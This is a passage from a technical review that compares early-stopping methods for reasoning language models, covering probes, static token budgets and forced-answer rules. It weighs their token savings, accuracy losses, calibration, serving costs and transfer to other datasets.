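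The software stops when the wealth reaches 1 divided by a chosen error level, which is 10 for a 10% level and 100 for a 1% level. With the maximum bet and a constant gain of 0.4, the wealth grows by 20% per step and reaches 10 after 13 steps and 100 after 26. The software uses a second e-process, which bets on a falling signal, to determine when to give up.

The guarantee assumes that the signal has no upward trend, so the average gain at each step is zero or negative, whatever happened before. No betting strategy can then make money on average. If a gambler starts with 1, never goes into debt and quits on reaching 10, the chance of reaching 10 is at most 10%, because a higher chance would make the average final wealth more than 1. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for any number of steps, so it accounts for the repeated chances to reach the threshold without needing any calibration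 questions.

But the guarantee only limits false alarms about the *signal*. Lee and colleagues' main signal is the number of consecutive forced answers that agree, capped at eight and divided by eight. If the model repeats a wrong answer several times, the signal really rises, so the assumption behind the guarantee is false and the guarantee doesn't apply. Using a probe's score instead would avoid the many forced answers, but it would have the same problem whenever the score rose before the answer was right.

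Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measure its effect. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, the method stopped prematurely on an average of 25.6% of traces at the 10% level (range 16.0% to 40.8%) and 13.5% at the 1% level. As a share of the traces that would have ended in a right answer, the averages were 36.3% at the 10% level and 19.2% at the 1% level.

They also derive a weaker limit that allows the signal to rise. Under this limit, the chance of stopping is at most the error level times the expected wealth at the end of the trace. The smallest expected wealth they report is 158, so even at the 1% error level the limit is 1.58, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

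The error level is still a useful control, since lower levels consistently led to fewer wrong stops. But it does not equal the share of answers that the rule will lose, which can vary widely between datasets at the same level. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step for applications with a strict limit on errors. An operator could use Learn-then-Test to test error levels in order from smallest to largest, which would again require at least 59 labelled questions for a 5% limit.

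## Tokens saved, and the comparison with simpler stopping rules

Most papers compare a stopping rule with full reasoning and report how many tokens the rule saves and how much accuracy changes. Nearly every probe looks worthwhile by that measure. A harder test is whether the probe saves more tokens than a rule that needs no classifier, such as a static budget, which gives every question the same token limit.

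### Savings on familiar tasks

For each result in the table, the training and test questions came from similar sources. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems.

| Probe | Model | Test set | Accuracy, full → early | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 88.6% → 88.2% | 24% |
| Wu and colleagues | three models | 50 questions from s1K | about the same | up to 60% |
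| Liu and Wang | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.8% → 96.6% | 44.5% |
| Liu and Wang | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 98.0% → 93.0% | 31.6% |
| Akgül and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 91.0% → 90.8% | 22.4% |
| Akgül and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 68.0% → 76.2% | 35.5% |
| Nagle and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 91.1% → 90.7% | 54.9% |
| Nagle and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HumanEval | 94.9% → 95.7% | 30.1% |
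| Nagle and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 74.4% → 69.4% | 29.3% |
| Nagle and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 58.0% → 55.7% | 14.3% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | about the same | up to 80% |

Each row is one point on a curve, because a lower threshold saves more tokens but usually lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saved 24% of tokens with a threshold of 0.85. At 0.9, they saved 19%, and accuracy was the same as with full reasoning. Accuracy at the two thresholds differed by 0.4 points, or about two questions in 500, which could easily be chance.

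The two results for QwQ-32B on MATH-500 may lie on nearly the same curve of accuracy loss against savings, though they look very different. When Akgül and colleagues lowered their confidence setting from 95% to 90%, the saving rose to 28.6% and the loss of accuracy to 2 points. At 80%, the saving was 36.4% and the loss 4 points. Interpolating between these settings gives a loss of a little under 3 points at a saving of 31.6%, compared with the 5 points Liu and Wang lost. In Liu and Wang's table, 24 of the 25 accuracies on MATH-500 are whole percentages, so they probably tested on 100 of its questions, which would make the difference between the two losses about two questions. Their GSM8K accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions and a loss of a single question.

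Savings tend to be largest where the model needs little reasoning. On the factual questions in NaturalQuestions, Liu and Wang's probe cut QwQ-32B's token use by 48% while accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0%. The 80% saving on MMLU-Redux is plausible for the same reason. On the related but harder MMLU-Pro, Dong and colleagues found that for 52.3% of questions, Qwen3-32B was right both when forced to answer before any reasoning and when forced to answer after all of it. These make up nearly two thirds of the questions it eventually got right, and any rule that stops early will do well on them.

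On GPQA and AIME, Nagle and colleagues' probe saved fewer tokens and lost more accuracy. Its score typically jumps when the model reaches the answer to an easy question, but on these harder questions it often rises without a clear step. On GPQA, the median stop came after the point labelled as the answer's arrival, however early or late that was in the trace, and long after it when the answer came early, so the probe missed some of the available savings.

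### How a savings figure can mislead

Akgül and colleagues report their largest savings, 70–95% on GSM8K and MATH, with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia. They note that this model tends to write until it reaches their 13,000-token cap. The other two models averaged 1,751 and 1,406 tokens on GSM8K, so Nemotron was mostly failing to stop on problems that need a few lines of arithmetic.

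If a trace never ends by itself, the percentage of tokens saved depends on the cap. A rule that stops after 2,600 tokens saves 50% with a cap of 5,200, 80% with a cap of 13,000 and 90% with a cap of 26,000. Ending such traces is useful to a service that runs the model, but a lower cap followed by a forced answer would save much of the same amount. The Nemotron figures are therefore weak evidence that the probe recognizes finished answers.

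The cap may also explain why a rule that stops early can raise accuracy so much. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table gained 8.2 points on MATH-500, from 68.0 to 76.2. The paper's summary reports this as 12 points, but 12% is the relative increase. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens without answering, whereas the probe stopped it after 2,543 tokens with the right answer. On AIME 2024, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 13,427 tokens including its answer, so nearly every trace must have reached the cap. Much of the gain on MATH-500 probably comes from getting answers from traces that would otherwise have reached the cap without one. A fairer baseline would force an answer from every trace that reaches the cap.

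The reported savings also depend on how researchers average them. Nagle and colleagues average the percentage saved on each trace, so a short trace counts as much as a long one, but an operator pays for the total number of tokens. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 14,499 tokens to 10,970, which is a saving of 24.3%, compared with 29.3% when averaged by trace. The saving in total tokens is 51.9% on MATH-500 and 12.2% on GPQA. On all three benchmarks, this saving is modestly smaller than the per-trace average because the probe cuts a smaller share of the longer traces.

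Zhang and colleagues, and Nagle and colleagues in their accuracy tests, ran the probe over finished traces, found the first place where it would have stopped, and counted the tokens up to there. This replay method is reasonable because a stopping rule doesn't affect anything the model writes before it stops. A live test by Dong and colleagues supports it. They used a rule that reads forced answers and sampled new traces for the same questions. Because the traces differed, the rule stopped where the replay had predicted in only 53–58% of requests. But the overall share of early stops was within 5 percentage points of the prediction, and the ratio of tokens used to tokens in full reasoning was within 0.06.

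Replay leaves out the few tokens a live system needs for the forced answer when it stops. The number of uncounted tokens is larger for rules that force many answers. DEER, a widely used rule without a trained classifier, forces a trial answer at words such as "wait" and stops if the model is confident enough in it. Akgül and colleagues say that they count all generated tokens, but also that for DEER this total equals the length of the visible text. That text excludes the trial answers DEER rejects, so DEER probably used somewhat more tokens than they report.

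Small tests make it hard to detect a loss of accuracy. On 50 questions, a rule that lost no right answers could still have a true lost-correct risk as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). On a 30-problem AIME exam, one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

A comparison at a single threshold can be just as misleading. Nagle and colleagues trained a version of their probe that decides only at paragraph breaks. At the same threshold of 0.7, it removed 82% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MATH-500, and accuracy fell to 80.8%, about what the model scored when prompted to skip reasoning altogether (80.7%). They conclude that a probe has to decide at every token, but the result is clearer evidence that 0.7 is far too low for paragraph breaks. A higher threshold might have produced a good rule, but finding out would require a comparison at equal accuracy.

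### The static budget under one risk limit

Dong and colleagues calibrated every rule to the same 5% limit on lost-correct risk, then compared how many tokens each one saved. They tested 15 model-benchmark pairs and averaged each result over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

The static budget forces a single answer at a length chosen from candidates spaced every 128 tokens up to 1,024 and every 256 beyond that. It was compared with a learned rule, the forced-answer classifier, which is trained on safe-to-stop labels and checks the trace at up to 14 points. The classifier uses the model's confidence in the forced answer, how often that answer has repeated, the number of tokens so far, and how often the text contains words such as "wait".

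Averaged over all pairings, the static budget saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule 22.7%. Some individual pairings showed large differences, some favoring the static budget and others the learned rule. The table also includes a rule that stops once enough consecutive forced answers agree.

| Benchmark and model | Static budget | Answer agreement | Learned rule on forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
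| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 23.8% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| MATH-500, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.2% | 8.1% | 14.9% |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 11.9% | 29.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 8.8% | 19.2% |

A static token budget does badly when a few answers arrive very late, because the limit has to be long enough for them. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B settles on its answer only after 5,835 tokens for a tenth of the questions it gets right. On MMLU-Pro the figure is 2,048 tokens, so the budget can be much shorter.

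On MMLU-Pro, the budget also benefits from cutting long traces on questions that the model gets wrong anyway, which adds no risk. This explains only part of the budget's lead, although Dong and colleagues name it as the source. Wrongly answered questions account for 5.6 points of the budget's 14.3-point lead for Qwen3-32B, and for roughly 60–80% of its smaller leads for the other three models. The learned rule's signals also seem less useful on this benchmark, since removing the confidence features raised its savings for all four models.

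Which rule does better can depend on the risk limit. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, the learned rule led by 14.6 points at a 5% limit and trailed by 3.6 points at 20%. The better rule changed at least once between these limits in 8 of the 15 pairings. Some of the smaller differences also depend on which traces the model happened to write. When Dong and colleagues sampled new traces for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the learned rule ranged from 5.2 points behind the budget to 3.4 points ahead.

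An operator can test both kinds of rule on the same calibration questions and, of those that pass, use the one that saves the most tokens. This saved 23.7% of tokens on average, slightly more than using either kind of rule everywhere.

On GSM8K, a well-chosen token limit removes a third of Qwen3-32B's tokens without any classifier, although accuracy falls by 3 points. A probe's saving is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many tokens a fixed limit would save for the same loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' probe beat a simpler rule that stops every trace after the same number of intermediate answers. With the probe's threshold at 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% under the rule for a similar number of tokens. That is good evidence for the probe, although a fixed number of answers isn't the same as a fixed number of tokens. On a hard problem, the model may generate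 thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, and the rule doesn't stop it before then.

Liu and Wang compared their probe with a prompt that sets a budget and asks the model to keep its reasoning short. They conclude that the probe saves more tokens with equal or better accuracy. On GSM8K with QwQ-32B, both methods saved 44.5% of tokens, and the probe was more accurate (96.6% against 95.2%). But on MATH-500, the prompt saved more tokens than the probe for four of the five models. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt saved 30.2% at 87% accuracy, while the probe saved 23.7% at 86%. These results weaken the case for the probe, since the prompt needs no training or access to the model's internals.

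### Confidence and agreement

Rules that rely on a single signal from the forced answers did worse than the static budget in most of Dong and colleagues' tests. They tried four signals: the model's confidence in its answer, the entropy of its predictions, a sudden rise in confidence, and agreement between consecutive answers. A policy that chose among all four saved fewer tokens than the static budget in 13 of the 15 pairings, and the agreement rule alone saved fewer in 14.

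Forcing answers added little overhead in these tests, so overhead doesn't explain the result. A model sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence, or repeats it several times, on a question it would later get right. Keeping such cases below 5% of questions requires a threshold so strict that the rule rarely stops early. The learned rule can combine signals, for example by requiring more confidence early in the trace than late. On average across the two mathematics benchmarks and both Qwen3 models, its savings fell by 9.7 points without the confidence features and by 5.6 points without the trace-length features.

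With a loose setting and a check after every sentence, Liu and Wang's agreement rule removed 77.2% of QwQ-32B's tokens on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 98% to 59%. Neighbouring sentences often lead to the same forced answer because little has changed between them.

Published comparisons with DEER differ so much that we can learn little about DEER from them. Akgül and colleagues found that with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, DEER saved 22.1% of tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy, practically the same as their probe. Nagle and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, where accuracy on the same benchmark fell by 11.2 points. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 21.4%, slightly below the 22.0% that the model scored without reasoning, although DEER still used two thirds of the tokens. DEER was probably badly configured for that model, since it used thousands of tokens and did no better than skipping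 reasoning. Nagle and colleagues describe their version as checking the average probability of the tokens in each chunk, which also differs from checking a trial answer.

They also tested Dynasor, which forces an answer every 64 tokens and stops when eight in a row agree. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it removed 59% of the reasoning, about as much as their probe, but accuracy fell to 78.3%, compared with 90.7% for the probe. On HumanEval the two were close, at 94.5% and 95.7%. Eight identical answers span 448 tokens from first to last, which is a small part of a hard mathematics trace and a larger part of an easy one. A fixed count therefore stops too early on some questions and too late on others.

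### A hidden-state probe under the same limit

Dong and colleagues also tested a linear probe on hidden states, with Qwen3-8B and two benchmarks. It reads one layer's state at the same 14 points in the trace, and they trained it on the safe-to-stop label after reducing each state to 64 numbers. At the 5% limit, it compares with the other rules as follows:

| Benchmark | Static budget | Hidden-state probe | Learned rule on forced answers |
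|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 14.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 18.9% | 26.0% |

In the most direct comparison of the two approaches, the probe was no better than the static budget on mathematics and clearly worse on average on MMLU-Pro. But the probe was weak, with an AUROC on the training questions of 0.69 for MATH-500 and 0.73 for MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues' probe for an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.84 on MATH.

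One likely reason for the probe's weaker result is where it reads the hidden state. The 14 points fall at fixed token counts, so the state often comes from the middle of a sentence, where a classifier that sees only one token's state tends to do worse. The probe was also limited to five stopping places between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, although the learned rule that beat it had the same limit.

Dong and colleagues tried other layers and added the token count as a feature, but savings stayed between 12.6% and 16.6% on MATH-500. The final layer had the lowest AUROC of the four they tried, 0.65, but saved 16.2%, slightly more than the layer they had selected. This may be because a stopping rule uses only the highest scores, while AUROC also measures how well a classifier ranks states far below the threshold. The differences are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

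A fair test would compare a static budget with a stronger probe, such as the one Nagle and colleagues built, under the same risk limit. Their results suggest that the probe would do well on mathematics. On MATH-500 it removed 52% of all tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while the static budget for the same model saved 13.7% and lost 2.2 points. This comparison is indirect, because the traces came from different runs and Nagle and colleagues did not fix a risk limit, but those details cannot easily explain so large a difference. Their probe did much worse on GPQA, where it saved 12% of all tokens and lost 2.3 points.

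### Training the model to reason less

An operator who can change the model's weights can instead train it to skip reasoning on easy questions. AdaptThink is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained this way with reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues compared it with stopping rules on the original model. In this comparison, they used the model's own final response as the reference and included that response's tokens in the count.

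| Benchmark | Original accuracy | AdaptThink: accuracy, saving | Best stopping rule: accuracy, saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 90.4%, 36.4% | 86.0%, 19.6% (learned) |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9%, 56.3% | 86.8%, 24.9% (static) |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7%, 19.6% | 55.9%, 28.5% (static) |

On mathematics, AdaptThink is better than the stopping rules in every respect. It saves about twice as many tokens as the best of them and is more accurate than the original model. If someone has already trained such a model for the task, there is little reason to use a stopping rule on the original model instead.

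The MMLU-Pro result is harder to judge. AdaptThink got wrong 9.5% of the questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly, well above the 5% limit. But it also got right about 8.5% that the original had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only one point. Some of these changes would occur between two runs of the same model, because sampled answers vary. A stopping rule avoids much of that variation because it shares its trace with full reasoning up to the point where it stops. The 5% limit is therefore a stricter test for a retrained model than for a stopping rule.

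Retraining with reinforcement learning requires much more computation than fitting a small classifier and can change the model's behaviour in other ways. A stopping rule leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can adjust or remove it at any time. The operator could also use a probe on a model trained with AdaptThink, although a model that reasons less leaves fewer tokens to save.

### The price of checking

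A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,000 multiplications per score. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion per token, so running the probe at every token adds less than a millionth to the computation. Forcing a five-token answer at every token would make the model generate six times as many tokens, so only a probe can realistically check that often.

Most rules check far less often, and the number of tokens they use for checking then depends partly on the length of each forced answer. In Dong and colleagues' tests, forced answers average 4–11 tokens if the software stops at the first line break. Without that limit, some models add an explanation, and the average for Qwen3-8B on AQuA is 41.8 tokens. On GSM8K with the same model, the learned rule saved 45.7% of tokens with short answers. If every forced answer used the maximum of 48 tokens, it would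 save 23.8%, less than the static budget's 33.1%.

The other part of the cost is the input that the model has to process again. To force an answer, the software sends the question and the reasoning so far as input, and if the rule doesn't stop generation, it sends them again to continue the trace. A server that keeps its computations for the earlier text can branch from them without processing that text again, but an outside customer may have to pay for the repeated input. Let *p* be the price of one such input token relative to one output token. Dong and colleagues use *p* = 0 for a server that can branch, 0.025 for a service that discounts stored text, and 0.25 for one that charges the normal input price.

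Allen's trace shows the effect. Suppose the question takes 50 tokens and reasoning stops after 768 tokens. A rule that forces an answer at each of the six checkpoints up to that point generates 28 answer tokens and resends 3,878 tokens. A probe or a static budget forces only one answer. The table gives the total cost in units of one output token.

| Rule | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.025 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
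| Full reasoning | 1,065 | 1,065 | 1,065 |
| One forced answer, at the stop | 773 | 793 | 978 |
| Forced answers at all six checkpoints | 796 | 893 | 1,766 |

At the highest overhead per check (*p*), checking six times takes far more computation than letting the model finish. Across the two mathematics benchmarks and both Qwen3 models, the learned rule stopped outperforming the static budget at values of *p* between 0.026 and 0.079. Checking less often reduces the overhead but gives the rule fewer chances to stop. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, using two checkpoints instead of 14 reduced the saving at *p* = 0 from 50.6% to 23.7%.

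At *p* = 0.25 on MATH-500, Dong and colleagues' hidden-state probe saved 9.5% of tokens, compared with 7.1% for the static budget and none for the learned rule with 14 checkpoints. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved more than the probe, 22.5% against 14.7%.

This advantage is smaller in practice, though. A customer who pays for repeated input through an outside service usually can't read the model's hidden states. An operator who runs the model can read them, but spends much less on repeated input. When Dong and colleagues turned off the stored computations, so that the server had to reprocess the text at every check, the learned rule took only 2–4% more time per generated token than full reasoning. Reading text is much faster than generating it. So for most operators who could use a probe, the quality of its score matters more than its low running cost.

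Generating the training traces and forced answers for the learned rule uses tokens once, up front. In the seven pairings where the rule beat the static budget, it had to serve 2,170–5,210 requests before its extra savings made up for those tokens. Nagle and colleagues estimate about 200,000 requests for their much larger probe, but they count GPU time and compare with full reasoning. Fewer training questions can be enough. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule led the budget by 15.0 points when trained on 50 questions and by 17.0 when trained on the full set of 500. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, however, using fewer questions reduced the lead from 11.5 points to 4.3. None of these estimates includes the work of finding the right answers.

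### Response time and memory

Fewer tokens generally mean a proportionally shorter wait. Dong and colleagues served Qwen3-8B with 16 requests running at once, and every rule's average time per token was within 2% of full reasoning's. On MATH-500, the learned rule took 80% as long as full reasoning and the static budget took 93% as long. On MMLU-Pro, the learned rule took 65% as long and the static budget 60%.

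The static budget shortens only traces that exceed its limit, while the learned rule also shortens typical requests. On MMLU-Pro, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 with the learned rule and 48 with the budget. The median was 31 seconds with full reasoning, 21 with the learned rule and 32 with the budget. A service that has promised a maximum waiting time may prefer the budget, but most users would notice the learned rule more.

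DEER, a forced-answer rule, cuts response time by 27.9–40.1% according to its developers, but Min and colleagues found it slower than full reasoning on their system and blamed the trial answers. Dong and colleagues' result suggests that reprocessing text isn't enough to explain such a slowdown. Starting each extra call may take longer in some serving software.

Nagle and colleagues timed their probe with one request running at a time. On a subset of MATH-500, the average time per problem fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds for Qwen3-8B and from 43.4 to 18.8 seconds for Qwen3-14B, though these averages have wide margins of error. Multiplying time by generation speed gives about 61% fewer tokens for Qwen3-8B on this subset, compared with 52% fewer on the full benchmark. At the same speeds, a 52% reduction in tokens would save about 46% of the time.

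Their test doesn't show how the probe performs on a busy server, because production software processes many requests together and their prototype does not yet support this. The effect on memory is promising, though, since the server stores computations for every token in a trace and shorter traces need less space. For Qwen3-8B, median peak memory per request fell by 50% on MATH-500 and by 22% on GPQA, while the probe's own weights take up 368 megabytes. On a server with full memory, this could allow more simultaneous requests, a benefit that the number of tokens saved doesn't measure.

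### Which models researchers have tested

All of these results come from models with open weights, because a probe needs access to the hidden states. The models date from 2025 and range from 1.5 billion parameters to 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1). Most of the measurements use the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 series. The newest models are the Ministral-3 reasoning models from December 2025, which Nagle and colleagues tested at 8 and 14 billion parameters. With the larger one, their probe removed 56% of the reasoning on MATH-500 and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, a larger loss than with either Qwen3 model.

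How many tokens a probe can save depends heavily on how much the model overthinks. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes only 153 tokens of reasoning on average, and Dong and colleagues' learned rule saved nothing, but on the same questions it removed about half of Qwen3-32B's tokens. A probe could also save little on a newer model that reasons more concisely, so an operator can't assume that a percentage measured on Qwen3 will hold for that model.

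## Transfer to other datasets, settings and models

A probe can have lower AUROC, worse calibration or both on questions unlike those it was trained on. An operator can correct for poor calibration by choosing a new threshold, but this won't help if the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Ranking and calibration on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested their correctness probes on the dataset each was trained on and on other datasets. The table gives AUROC, then calibration error, for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. The last row is for a probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

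| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| Same dataset | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in performance. On AIME, the probe trained on logic puzzles ranks answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but it has the largest calibration error in the table.

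The MATH probe's AUROC falls to 0.63 on KnowLogic, mostly because the puzzles themselves are difficult, as even a probe trained on them reaches only 0.67. The logic probe ranks mathematics answers better than answers to its own kind of puzzle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probes do not transfer reliably between logic and mathematics. For this model, that conclusion applies more to calibration than to ranking. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model it applies to both, as the logic probe's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.67 and its calibration error was 0.36.

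The MATH probe is also worst calibrated on AIME for the 8-billion-parameter model. Across the other five models, its calibration error on AIME ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 and its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. These ranges are rough because the AIME test has at most 30 problems.

For QwQ-32B, the MATH probe scored only 0.55 on GSM8K, little better than guessing, although GSM8K is the easier dataset. The same probe scored 0.87 on AIME, and the logic probe also did badly on GSM8K (0.61), so the problem seems to be this model's GSM8K answers. Mislabeling may be partly responsible. About 17% of QwQ-32B's intermediate answers on GSM8K are labeled wrong, although the model gets only about 5% of the questions wrong. Some of those intermediate answers may be correct results of earlier steps that the grading model treated as attempts at the whole question, and a probe trained on MATH would probably not score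 them low.

### Why the same score means something else

A calibrated score depends on how common right answers are in the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, about 77% of the 8-billion-parameter model's intermediate answers were right on MATH and 35% on AIME. Suppose the probe gives an answer 0.85, which on MATH means an 85% chance of being right. Its meaning on AIME follows from the odds:

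1. On MATH, the odds at this score are 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67.
2. Before seeing the score, the odds on MATH are 0.77 / 0.23 = 3.35. The score therefore multiplies the odds by 5.67 / 3.35 = 1.69.
3. On AIME, the odds before seeing the score are 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. Multiplying by 1.69 gives 0.91.
4. Odds of 0.91 are a probability of 0.91 / 1.91 ≈ 0.48.

An answer with a score of 0.85 has about an 85% chance of being right on MATH, but therefore close to a 50% chance on AIME. By the same calculation, an answer with a score of 0.95 has about a 75% chance of being right on AIME. To stop only at AIME answers with at least an 85% chance of being right, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 0.85 to 0.97.

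The calculation assumes that only the share of right answers changes between the datasets, while the distribution of scores among right answers and the distribution among wrong answers stay the same. If that were exactly true, the AUROC would also stay the same, because it depends only on those two distributions. It fell from 0.84 to 0.76, but chance could explain the difference because there were so few AIME problems.

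The calibration errors allow a second check. The shares of correct answers above come from the training questions, and the AIME test used the 2025 exam, which was harder for the model. The probes' accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 70% of the test answers were correct on MATH and about 12% on AIME. With those shares, a score of 0.85 on MATH would correspond to a probability of about 0.25 that an AIME answer is correct.

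For the MATH probe, the mean squared gap between score and label on MATH was 0.14. If the probe was perfectly calibrated there, its scores averaged about 0.80 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. On AIME, where 12% of answers were right, the same averages would give a mean score of 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.46 ≈ 0.50, which is 38 percentage points too high. The measured calibration error was 28 points, and the average overconfidence cannot be larger than that. So the probe gave AIME answers lower scores than similar MATH answers, but not low enough. The lower share of right answers on AIME is more than enough to explain the whole error.

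A probe moved to harder questions than it was trained on tends to be overconfident and stop generation too early, which loses right answers. On easier questions, it tends to be underconfident and stop too late, which only wastes tokens. Calibration error counts both kinds of error alike. The logic probe's calibration errors of 0.19 on MATH and 0.31 on AIME look similar, but 44% of its training answers were right, so it was probably underconfident on MATH and overconfident on AIME.

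The harm from a misplaced threshold also depends on how sharply the score rises. If the score jumps from 0.05 to 0.99 when the model reaches the answer, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 stop it at the same place. Nagle and colleagues lowered their threshold from 0.9 to 0.1. On MATH-500 and HumanEval, this removed a further 8% and 17% of the reasoning with little change in accuracy. On GPQA, where the score often climbs gradually, it removed a further 27% and accuracy fell by 4%. A misplaced threshold therefore matters most on hard questions, where it is also most likely to occur.

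### Stopping on unfamiliar questions

Akgül and colleagues trained and calibrated one correctness probe per model on MATH, then tested each probe on other benchmarks. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B at the 95% confidence setting. AMC is an easier American mathematics competition than AIME, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Test set | Accuracy, full → early | Tokens saved |
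|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.0% → 90.8% | 22.4% |
| GSM8K | 95.2% → 93.7% | 25.6% |
| AMC 2023 (40 questions) | 90.0% → 82.5% | 26.2% |
| AIME 2024 (30 questions) | 70.0% → 63.3% | 19.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% → 84.9% | 24.6% |

The losses were three questions on AMC and two on AIME. That means at least five premature stops in 70 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. The losses are clearer at lower confidence settings. At 70% confidence, accuracy fell to 60.0% on AMC and 46.7% on AIME, a drop of 30 points on one of the two, while accuracy on CommonsenseQA was almost unchanged at 84.4% and the saving there rose to 61.4%.

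Akgül and colleagues take the CommonsenseQA result as a sign that the probe detects sufficient reasoning in general, not only in mathematics. The evidence for this is weak, because even DEER, which uses no probe, saved 39.0% on CommonsenseQA without losing accuracy. If QwQ-32B can answer most of these questions without reasoning, almost any early stop is harmless, whatever the probe detects. A fairer test would be a non-mathematical task on which stopping at random points causes many wrong answers.

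Boppana and colleagues applied their MMLU-Redux attention probes to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, which was possible because both tests have four answer options. Averaged over all positions in a trace, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final choice 67.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% on MMLU-Redux. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure on GPQA-Diamond was 50.7%. Part of the drop is due to question difficulty rather than poor transfer, since on harder questions the model often has no answer yet early in the trace.

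Boppana and colleagues report in their summary that early stopping saved 30% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the body of the paper, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 80% confidence saved 50% of tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. The two figures presumably come from different confidence thresholds. DeepSeek-R1's probe stayed well calibrated on the new test, while GPT-OSS's probe became overconfident and saved fewer tokens for each point of accuracy lost.

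This system also returns the probe's prediction as the answer instead of forcing the model to write one, which restricts it to multiple-choice questions. Poor transfer matters more here because the probe's errors become wrong answers. When an ordinary stopping probe stops at a bad moment, the model still writes the answer and may get it right.

Boppana and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek-R1 probe on 19 GPQA questions, which changed its accuracy by 0.01 points, and concluded that direct transfer is enough. But in their earlier tuning runs, a probe trained from scratch at the same learning rate never rose above chance, even with thousands of MMLU questions. Training on 19 questions at that rate can hardly have moved the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much a properly tuned update would help.

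Wu and colleagues trained probes for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on 500 questions from s1K and tested them on three other benchmarks. The probes saved up to 60% of tokens on held-out s1K questions, but at most 20% on the new benchmarks. They beat a static budget on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond but only matched it on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, the consistency probe mainly cut short long traces and traces for questions that the model got wrong anyway.

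When some probes transfer poorly, they err on the safer side by stopping too late. Nagle and colleagues trained versions of their first-arrival probe on one domain at a time. On Python problems, the version trained on MATH worked about as well as the version trained on code. Both removed 33% of the reasoning, with 95% and 96% accuracy. On GPQA, the code version removed only 4% of the reasoning, compared with 18% for the science version, but was more accurate. On unfamiliar material, these probes often stopped late or hardly at all, so they saved little reasoning, but the user still got the answer that full reasoning would have given.

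### Does the consistency label transfer better than correctness?

Every trace has a final answer, however hard the question is, so a consistency score should in principle keep its meaning better when difficulty changes.

Wu and colleagues found that, on the three new benchmarks, their consistency probe was more accurate than the correctness probe for a given number of tokens, even though the correctness probe was trained on an answer key. The consistency probe also generally kept the loss of accuracy within the chosen error level, while the correctness probe was overconfident. They describe this as fulfilling the theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover questions from a different source than the calibration set. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

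Nagle and colleagues retrained both probes on s1K for four newer models and concluded the opposite, that the correctness probe performed better. Their results for Qwen3-8B show why the two studies are hard to compare:

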